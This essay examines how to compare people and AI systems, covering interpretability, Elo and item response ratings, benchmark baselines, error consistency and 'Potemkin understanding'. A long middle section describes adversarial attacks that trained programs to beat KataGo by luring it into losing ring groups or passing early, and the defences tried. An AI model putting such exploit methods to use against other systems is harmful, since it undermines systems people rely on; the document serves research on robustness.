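Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a program to assess mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the program is not given applicants' race. The applicant's side then submits ten equally qualified applications, and the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. The bank was right about how the program was built but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If the program is a decision tree, an auditor may discover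 that it uses addresses in poor neighbourhoods. If it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible.

Grokking, a real phenomenon, shows the same gap. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. For a long time, the network seemed only to memorise its training examples. Then it abruptly began to do well on examples it had never seen. Measures of a network's internal complexity typically fall during such a change. The architecture, data and training rule stayed the same throughout, so knowing them was not enough to tell whether the network would succeed or fail on new examples.

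*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what it would mean to understand a network if one knew all its connections, the activity of every neuron, its learning rule and everything it had learned from. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) propose an answer in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines well enough to teach them. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that meaningful understanding has to be compact enough for people to grasp and communicate. If engineers had such an account of a trained network, they could write the network directly without training it.

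Whether a compact account exists depends on the task. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 options per move, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and a rule that eliminates half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. A short list of the best rules always omits much that would still improve a player's game.

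Lillicrap and Kording expect broad, human-like ability to be even harder to compress, because so much of it consists of particular facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, and they know similar things about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. These facts can't be derived from a short principle. Some scientists hope to describe the brain at an intermediate level, much as physicists predict the behaviour of a gas from its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They conclude that scientists should study how networks and brains learn, because compact rules do exist for learning.

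This advice is sensible for someone who wants to build a better network, but it is less useful for comparing two finished systems. The training method and data support some rough predictions, for example that a network trained only on English will not translate Latin, but they rarely show which of two well-trained systems will do better on a new kind of problem.

The argument is also limited, because it concerns an account of everything a network does, while a comparison usually concerns one range of tasks. A network's method of adding could be compact even if its knowledge of balloons is not, and researchers have worked out a few such procedures inside language models. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that simple functions, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, can be modeled well. Thompson adds that what people find intelligible changes as they develop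 new concepts and tools, so later scientists may understand a network that baffles today's.

Even with full access to a network, explaining how it works may take an impractical number of experiments. The Transmitter reports that, in the worst case, the number of groups of neurons researchers would have to silence to fully explain a network's circuits grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even 300 neurons form about 10⁹⁰ groups. Actual networks may require far fewer experiments, but researchers cannot assume that they will.

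### Whether AI systems face a double standard

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a position paper, argues that it is unfair to demand an understanding of how AI produces its answers when nobody has that understanding of people either. Institutions rely on evidence of people's behaviour, without scanning their brains, when choosing them for jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics although nobody fully understands how they work. The paper attributes the stricter demand on AI to human exceptionalism, and proposes judging every method of studying AI by how well it predicts, including in unfamiliar conditions.

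It supports this with a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. One set of predictions came from a simple formula applied to the model's activations, and another from features of its behaviour. On questions unlike those used to fit the formula, the activation-based predictions were no better than chance, with a penalty of 0.501 on a scale where zero is perfect. The behavioural predictions scored 0.104. The experiment tested only one small model and one crude way of using its internal activity, but it suggests that access to a model's internals does not automatically lead to better predictions.

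The argument leaves out how much people already know about people. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, on a few roads, in that day's weather. The licence then covers motorways, fog and cities the candidate has never visited. The test alone could not justify this, so the examiner also relies on her long experience of other drivers and on the candidate's similarity to them and to herself. She assumes that someone who notices a cyclist in a red jacket will also notice one in a green jacket, and she is almost always right.

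An AI system may fail on cases that people find easy. Image classifiers, for example, have mislabeled pictures after changes invisible to people. Lipton explains that this matters for trust because handing control to a model has no expected downside if it makes mistakes only where people also make them, but human supervision may always be worth having if it fails where people find the task easy. Suppose that a radiologist and a program each misread five scans in a hundred. If the radiologist's five are all blurred, the hospital knows when to ask for a second opinion, but if the program's five include an obvious fracture, the hospital doesn't know which of the program's scans to check.

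The medical examples also depend on similarity. Doctors can apply the results of lithium trials to the next patient because his body is similar to those of earlier patients. Where it differs, they rely on what they do know of the mechanism. They know that the kidneys remove lithium from the blood, so they are careful with patients whose kidneys are failing.

The position paper does offer evidence that AI systems resemble people. It cites a correlation of 0.79 between language models and brains in next-word prediction. It also reports that when four families of models had fewer tokens for step-by-step working, they became worse at combining several steps but could still do simple pattern matching, much like people under mental load. These similarities concern averages over fairly ordinary tasks, but the examiner's confidence depends on similarity in unusual cases, where the classifiers differed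 from people.

AI systems are easier to test than people in one respect, because a tester can put ten thousand questions to identical copies of a model, while a person gets tired and remembers the earlier questions. Enough varied tests could make up for much of our lack of experience with a model, at least until a new one replaces it. The double-standard argument is therefore right that people can reasonably use an AI system without fully understanding how it works, but the system may need more testing than a person would.

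More tests of the same kind do not always reveal a model's flaws. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk. This was true in the records because doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, and further tests on similar records would only have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true. A doctor who could read the rule in the model would have seen the danger.

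## Does comparing two systems require understanding both?

The doctor who read the pneumonia model's rule could foresee a failure that the model's record gave no hint of. Cases like this suggest a general argument against ranking people and AI systems at all:

1. To call system A more capable than system B is to say what each would do on tasks that nobody has tried.
2. Only knowledge of a system's mechanism can tell us what it would do on such tasks.
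3. We lack this knowledge for brains, for neural networks, or for both.
4. So we cannot say which of them is more capable.

Premise 1 follows from the meaning of capability, which covers how a system would do on its next task as well as its past results. Premise 3 is close to true, because the builders of a language model know how they trained it but little about the procedure it learned, and neuroscientists know even less about the brain's procedures. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which can be read modestly as the claim that past results alone never justify a prediction about a new task. It cannot require certainty, because even someone who knows exactly how a calculator works has to assume that its circuits will behave tomorrow as they did today.

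### New tasks of a familiar kind

Chess players have made such predictions for decades without a theory of how anyone plays. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system they use, which gives each player a number R. In its usual form, it predicts player A's average score against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, with the formula

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and A should score 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After each game, both ratings move by a constant times the difference between the actual and the predicted score. With a constant of 20, a player who leads by 400 points drops about 18 points after a loss and gains about 2 after a win.

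The formula does not depend on how the players choose their moves, so it works the same way for a person, a program like Deep Blue and a neural network. It can also predict scores between players who have never met, using only results from other games. If A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 points ahead of C, A should score 0.76 against B, B should score 0.76 against C, and A should score 0.91 against C, even if A and C have never played each other.

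Random sampling supports predictions of a similar kind. Suppose that a library wants to transcribe 50,000 old index cards and picks 200 of them at random as a trial. A program transcribes 180 without a mistake, or 90%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

so the program's success rate on the whole collection probably lies between about 86 and 94%. A clerk transcribes 160 of 200 randomly chosen cards correctly, or 80%. The margin on the difference between them is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 7 points, so the program's lead is probably between 3 and 17 points. These figures depend on how the library picked the cards and not at all on how the program or the clerk reads handwriting. For the remaining cards, premise 2 is false.

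The comparison can even survive a few cards of a new kind. Suppose that a share q of a later collection is in an older script that neither has tried. At worst, the program fails on all of those cards and the clerk reads every one. If their rates on the familiar cards are p_A and p_B, the program still does better overall as long as

(1 − q)(p_A − p_B) > q

With a ten-point lead, this holds as long as the older script makes up less than about 9% of the cards. The library doesn't need to know how either of them would handle that script.

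This reasoning assumes that nobody is choosing the cards to make the program fail. In a contest, an opponent who finds one kind of task that a system fails can set that kind of task every time, which makes q equal to 1.

### The Go programs that lost to a simple trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, is among the strongest Go programs. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in "visits".

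Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. They then trained another program to beat it. The attacking program practised against frozen copies of KataGo, facing stronger ones as it improved, and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

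Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games, so too little computation can't be the whole explanation. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

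The attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Under Elo's formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.973/0.027), or about 620 points, which would place it far above every professional. But no set of Elo ratings can fit the fact that amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. The formula represents strength as a single number, which works well for ordinary players but not for the attacker.

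People could learn the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, lists 14 wins in 15 games against one such bot. Wang and colleagues call Pelrine a Go expert, while Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, call him an amateur. The forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* includes a second-hand report that a player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade, also succeeded. Other people have used the attack against several strong programs besides KataGo.

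From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games (0.08%) from positions in which a ring was forming. The original attacker won steadily less often, and eventually lost all 50 games against one of the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more ambitious defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives results for newly trained ring attackers. The networks had different amounts of search, so the rates are not a ranking of the defences.

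| Network under attack | Defence | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further practice, including positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Researchers' version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
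| Researchers' transformer program | A different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the second row won only 27% of its games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to block any one fixed attack. But a new attacker could usually find a slightly different ring. To a person, the differences between these rings are subtle, and none is much harder to defend against than another. Another new attacker didn't use rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

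The transformer result shows how a plausible but incomplete account of a mechanism can mislead. KataGo's network was convolutional, so its layers mainly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method breaks down for large groups. A transformer's attention layers connect distant points directly, so a transformer should have resisted the attack if the convolutional design were to blame, but it did not. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself, because such a program may never explore the positions in which its judgment fails.

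The weakness may still exist. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, lists circular groups among the positions Go programs still struggle with. KataGo moved to a transformer design in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the new networks as significantly stronger. No one seems to have published a test of them against the ring attack.

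In July 2026, KataGo also lost a match to the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, apparently for a different reason. Shin started with two free stones. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he said beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that he put his chance of winning with the handicap at about 10%. He lost the first game and won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the last game as calm play for territory, which does not sound like a ring attack. Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to tell. But results from even games had shown only that KataGo was stronger than people, not how many stones its advantage was worth. Either experts overestimated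 that number or Shin was lucky.

Whether KataGo is more capable than a person at Go depends on the range of opponents. KataGo does better than anyone against professionals on even terms, as its record gave good reason to predict, but an amateur does better against the ring attacker. Since neither does better against every opponent, neither ranks above the other across the full range.

### Two machines with the same record

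KataGo's record was misleading about how it would play against one kind of opponent. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case, a machine that is certain to fail despite a perfect record. Programmers would list every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. When an interrogator typed a message, the machine would find a conversation on the list that began with everything typed so far and print the next line. It would do as well in an hour of Turing's game as the people who wrote the list.

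Nobody could build Block's machine, because even if the interrogator had only 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each turn, twenty turns would allow 10⁶⁰ different sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But his argument required only that the machine be conceivable. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

The example also shows that knowing how a system works can help predict its behaviour. Suppose a tester has an hour's transcript from the machine and another from a person, and both are equally good. Nothing in them gives him a reason to expect the two to behave differently in the next minute. If both kinds of system were equally likely to produce a given transcript, seeing it doesn't change the odds of which kind produced it. Once he learns that one system is reading from a list of one-hour conversations,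 he can predict that it will have no reply in the sixty-first minute, while the person will carry on.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues use two smaller systems in *Machine understanding* to ask what understanding requires. Both systems give the distance an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of distances measured for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. LOOK-UP scores higher on an imagined test, 83% to 76%, because its measurements reflect air resistance and the formula does not.

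Someone who knows only the scores should expect LOOK-UP to do better, and on more questions like those on the test, it will. But if its table has no entry for 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP can't answer a question about that time, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Knowing how both systems work lets us predict that EQUATION will do better on times missing from the table. It also lets us predict that EQUATION will be wrong about a feather, or any fall long enough for air resistance to matter.

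These cases show that equal records do not always justify equal predictions. They do not establish premise 2, because a tester who didn't know how LOOK-UP worked could still have discovered its limits by asking about 2.5 seconds. Knowing the mechanism made it clear which question to ask, but Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness without such knowledge, by having a program search for it.

Test results can also rule out some mechanisms. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for a model with a trillion weights to store a separate answer for each. If such a model correctly adds 200 pairs chosen at random, it is almost certainly not relying on a table of sums. The tester can learn this without examining the model's internals, but still doesn't know whether the model's method works for eleven-digit numbers.

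### Understanding neither system, one, or both

The comparisons involving the index cards and ordinary chess do not require understanding either system. In other cases, understanding one system can be enough if it shows that the system will nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. For example, a calculator that keeps only eight digits cannot give the exact product of 12,345 and 67,890, because the answer, 838,102,050, has nine. A person with a pencil may make a mistake, but she will sometimes get it right, so predicting that she will do better on such products does not require a theory of her brain.

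Understanding only one of the systems is less useful when its performance falls in the middle of the scale. Suppose engineers understand a program well enough to predict that it will succeed at 60% of a new set of tasks. If they know only that the success rate of the people they are comparing it with is between 40% and 90%, they cannot say which will do better. More detail about the program would not help, so they would have to test the people or find a reason to narrow the range.

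Someone who understands both systems can compare them on more cases than anyone could test. Suppose two otherwise identical programs add whole numbers, one storing them in 32 binary digits and the other in 64. With the usual way of storing positive and negative numbers, the first cannot hold a total above 2,147,483,647, while the second can hold totals up to about nine quintillion. Someone who knows this can tell, without running either program, that the second gets every sum right that the first does, as well as many that the first gets wrong.

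Even this much understanding does not always show which system is better. Before the chess program Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, it chose moves using readable rules written by its developers. The developers still tested proposed changes by playing thousands of games between the old and new versions, because they could not tell from the code which would win more often. They knew the mechanism but relied on results to predict performance, whereas under Premise 2 only knowledge of the mechanism can support a prediction.

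### Whether people need less explaining than machines

Testers can usually try a new task on people, and they can try it on an AI system too, which often costs less. The option of testing people is therefore no reason to apply the argument mainly to the AI side of a comparison. The need for explanation becomes uneven when neither can be tested beforehand, as with an emergency that has never happened. The AI system then needs more explanation, because everyone already has a good idea of what people can do.

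People have an advantage in such comparisons because familiar tests rely on assumptions about human minds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that these assumptions may not hold for a language model, in which case a test validated on humans would not be informative. They discuss stories that psychologists use to test whether children can recognise that someone else has a false belief. In one type of story, a character sees a closed bag with a misleading label and has to guess what is inside. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well on such stories as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes, such as making the bag transparent, and the model's results fell sharply.

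GPT-3 is long out of date, but the example shows that the same score can justify a broad prediction about a child and only a narrow one about a model. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that children who pass are working out what the character believes. A model might pass by combining patterns from the many versions of these stories in its training data. A psychologist could have guessed from this possibility that transparent bags were worth trying.

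Language models often make mistakes that look human. The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that this is weak evidence that experience with people carries over to them, because quite different processes can go wrong in similar ways. A programmer can also predict a program's output by stepping through it in her head, though her brain works nothing like the computer. Similarly, the Go program KataGo played like an extremely strong human against ordinary opponents, but it misplayed positions in which an opponent had set up a ring of stones.

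The attack on KataGo, however, took about 2,200 GPU-days of computation, all of it against frozen copies of the program. Nobody can freeze a professional player and practise against her in this way, so nobody knows whether the same treatment would expose equally strange weaknesses in people. Optical illusions and confidence tricks suggest that it would expose some. Go players may be protected less by a lack of blind spots than by their ability to learn from a loss, since a player who has lost one ring of stones will watch for the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest protecting programs similarly, by updating them while opponents are still looking for an exploit.

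AI systems therefore need more explanation than humans do, but the difference is only one of degree. The driving examiner could rely on her experience of other drivers because her candidate was like them. For tasks far outside ordinary experience, such as spending months alone in space, researchers need to test or explain human abilities too.

Premise 2 holds only when a new task is out of distribution, meaning it differs in kind from the tasks a system was trained or tested on, and nobody can try the system on it or on a fair sample of similar tasks. A prediction then requires a reason to think that whatever produced the earlier successes will also work on the new task. Knowledge of the mechanism provides such a reason most directly. Long experience with similar systems can also provide one, and a determined search for failures that finds none gives some support. Step 4 follows only when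 people lack such a reason for at least one of the systems and the missing knowledge could change which system performs better. In 2021, this was true of KataGo against an opponent who builds rings, but not of KataGo against a professional on even terms.

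## Comparing people and AI systems by their behaviour

Researchers found KataGo's weakness through play alone. How well behavioural tests predict what people and AI systems will do on other tasks depends partly on how researchers build the tests and on whether people and AI systems find the same things difficult.

### Building the test

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish between human-level and human-like performance on such a test. A system is human-level at a task if it is right at least as often as people are, and human-like if it resembles people in its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. A program that solves equations by a method nobody would use may be human-level without being human-like. Only the level matters for comparing capability, but human-likeness is also useful in practice, because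 we can better predict a system from our experience of people if it fails where they do.

The tasks should fairly represent the range the claim covers, and the answer key has to be right. Ying and colleagues checked the keys of nine well-known benchmarks, most of them on social and moral reasoning or humour. They put 30 questions from each to 117 people recruited through Prolific, an online service that pays study participants. The participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. One benchmark labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive. Across that benchmark, they agreed with the key 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

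A model that matched 90% of these labels would seem far better than people at social judgment, though it might only have learned the habits of whoever wrote the labels. Mathematics benchmarks have errors too, but an expert can work out which answer is right.

The choice of people can also change the result. Suppose that members of the public average 70% on a set of yes-or-no medical questions and a model scores 78%. The model beats the average participant, but if five participants vote on each question and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. A group of doctors might do better still. All of these are legitimate human baselines, so anyone who claims that a model "outperforms humans" should name the group. A larger group also gives a more precise baseline. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, a baseline from nine people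 has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and one from 100 people has a margin of about three.

Human participants also need a reason to try to answer correctly. Online participants paid a flat fee earn the same whether they think about a question or click at random, and a human baseline that includes many random answers understates what people can do. Testers can offer a bonus for correct answers and include easy questions to identify participants who aren't reading. They should give people and models the same instructions, practice, tools and time, or report the differences.

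*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report their chemical and biological evaluations, turns much of this into a checklist. Developers should state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. They should also list any differences between the human and model versions of the test. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference. These details limit what readers can predict from the result. For example, a baseline from people without internet access is a poor guide to how people with access would perform.

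Comparisons with people can depend on the software around an AI model as well as the model itself. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its test made up of interactive puzzles, all of which people have solved. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which does not favour any developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model has in view. The model is well behind people by the first score but has almost caught up by the second. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for ranking models from different companies. The higher score is more relevant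 to someone who will use the model with OpenAI's features.

### CogGym: 258 experiments on people and models

Matching test conditions for people and models by hand is slow, and researchers who do it separately often reach conflicting results. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for matching conditions across many experiments. It uses 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on common-sense judgements about what another person believes, what caused an accident, who deserves the blame and how objects will move. For each experiment, an AI agent drafts a specification of the instructions, materials and questions, and a researcher corrects it against the original. Software then turns the specification into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so that people and models get closely matched instructions and the same answer choices.

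Wu and colleagues gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, asking each question ten times. They compared the models' average answers with people's using R², the square of the correlation between the two. R² is 1 if a model's averages and people's fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For reference, they split the human participants into random halves and measured how well one half matched the other, correcting for the smaller samples.

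| Material | Best model | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The true gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because two halves of one sample have more in common than two samples collected years apart. Repeat studies are therefore the fairer standard. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still matched the original averages considerably less closely, with an R² of 0.62 on the same experiments.

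R² also overlooks some differences, so a model that always assigned 20 points more blame than people do would still score 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, on a scale where 0 means identical. The best model came within 0.10 of people on text, while people came within 0.05 of each other. The researchers had to ask the models to describe a whole distribution of answers, because a model asked the same question ten times tends to give much the same answer each time.

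Larger models behaved more like people. Newer models did too, but among open-weight models, most of the difference between newer and older ones disappeared once Wu and colleagues accounted for size. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, but its fit varied widely within each topic, sometimes between experiments in the same paper. Its fit on one study of causal reasoning would therefore be of little help in predicting its fit on another.

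Most of these experiments can't show whether people or models are more capable, because there is no correct amount of blame to assign. Only 11 of the 258 had published accuracy figures. People averaged 79% on those and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more on the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. This is evidence against the idea that models differ from people on common sense because they are better at it, but it comes from only 11 experiments.

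### A common scale for ability and difficulty

To compare capabilities across many tasks, testers need a scale on which they can place both the systems and the tasks. Psychologists developed item response theory for this purpose, to analyse exams, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses it on language models. In its simplest form, each system has an ability θ, each question (or "item") has a difficulty b, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

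P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A system two units above the item succeeds 88% of the time, and a system two units below it succeeds 12% of the time. This is Elo's chess formula with the item as the opponent, and one unit equals about 174 rating points. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of results. Anyone can then predict how a system will do on an item that other systems have attempted but it has not, without knowing how any of the systems work.

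The formula assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for everyone. Suppose that people and a model had these success rates, which are invented:

| | Predict where a ball will roll | Give the chemical formula of caffeine |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 10% |
| Model | 50% | 99% |

According to the formula, the caffeine question is 4.4 units harder than the ball question for the people but 4.6 units easier for the model, so no pair of difficulties fits both rows. A computer would still calculate an ability for each system, but the figures would depend mainly on how many questions of each type the test contained.

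A single scale can be used for both people and models only if both find the same items harder. Strictly, the gaps in difficulty between items must also match. Otherwise, one group may do better on easy items and the other on hard ones, even if both rank the items in the same order of difficulty.

The research organisation METR relies on a version of this assumption. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The measure works to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The result also depends on how it is measured. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

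AI models that do well at one task do not always do well at another that people would consider similar. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared how 37 benchmarks ranked 52 small models. Two mathematics tests produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.86. But one test of common-sense reasoning had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with two others, and three summarising tests fell into three separate groups. An employer can reasonably expect someone who summarises news articles well to summarise scientific papers well too, but these results give little support for expecting the same of the models studied.

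The result may exaggerate the difference between the models and people. Zan and colleagues limited the models to fewer than ten billion weights so that size would not determine the rankings. Abilities usually look less related in a group whose members are similar in overall ability, and this would also be true of people. The models are also much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Whether two systems fail on the same items

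A more direct way to find out whether two systems find the same items difficult is to check whether they get the same ones wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call their measure of this error consistency. It treats each answer as simply right or wrong. Two systems with accuracies p_A and p_B will agree on some items by luck, either because both are right or because both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the expected rate of agreement is

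c_exp = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

Error consistency, κ, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the agreement the tester observes. Two systems that are each 90% correct should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items by chance. If they in fact agree on 94%, κ is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. On a test of 100 items, each system fails ten. With unrelated errors they would have about one failure in common, and with 94% agreement they have seven.

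Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to ten people and a range of image classifiers. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ on these pictures was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The two networks made nearly the same mistakes, and these were largely unrelated to the mistakes people made.

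Knowing which of these pictures people find hard would barely help predict which ones a network would get wrong. One scale of difficulty might work for people and another for networks, but no single scale would work for both. On black silhouettes, by contrast, the more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures can't be applied to current systems, though the method can.

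A high κ does not prove that two systems work in the same way, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. A low κ can benefit anyone who plans to use both systems. Suppose a radiologist and a program each misread ten scans in a hundred. If both read every scan, they will both be wrong on about seven in a hundred when κ is 0.67, but on only about one when their errors are unrelated.

### Whether a human exam is a valid test for a model

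Exams use a few questions to estimate how someone would answer many others. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions are enough to expose the mistake.

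Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and call the correct one f*. People's interpretations all belong to a limited set, F_h. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which f* is the only interpretation in F_h that is correct on every question. A good exam is built from keystones. But models' interpretations belong to their own set, F_l, which may include some that are right on every keystone question and wrong elsewhere. A model with one of these passes the exam without understanding the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways that people do.

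"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested how often models fail to use concepts they can define. Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of their definitions were correct. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28% of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

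In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, and then graded answers to them. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, again compared with 50% for guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a minimum because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then marks it right.

One objection is that people also fail to apply concepts they can define. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one in a table. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but they would need a human baseline to show how often people would fail on the whole set. Some of the answer keys are also questionable. In the part on psychological biases, experts judged whether posts from an internet forum showed a particular bias, and Ying and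 colleagues' results suggest that ordinary people would often disagree with such labels.

Mancoridis and colleagues also set a stricter condition than they need to. An exam is valid for models as long as it catches the misunderstandings models have, even if humans don't share them. Examiners could study how models go wrong and write questions to match. Mancoridis and colleagues tried longer keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found only a modest improvement. But the added questions were of the same sort and were not chosen to expose errors peculiar to models.

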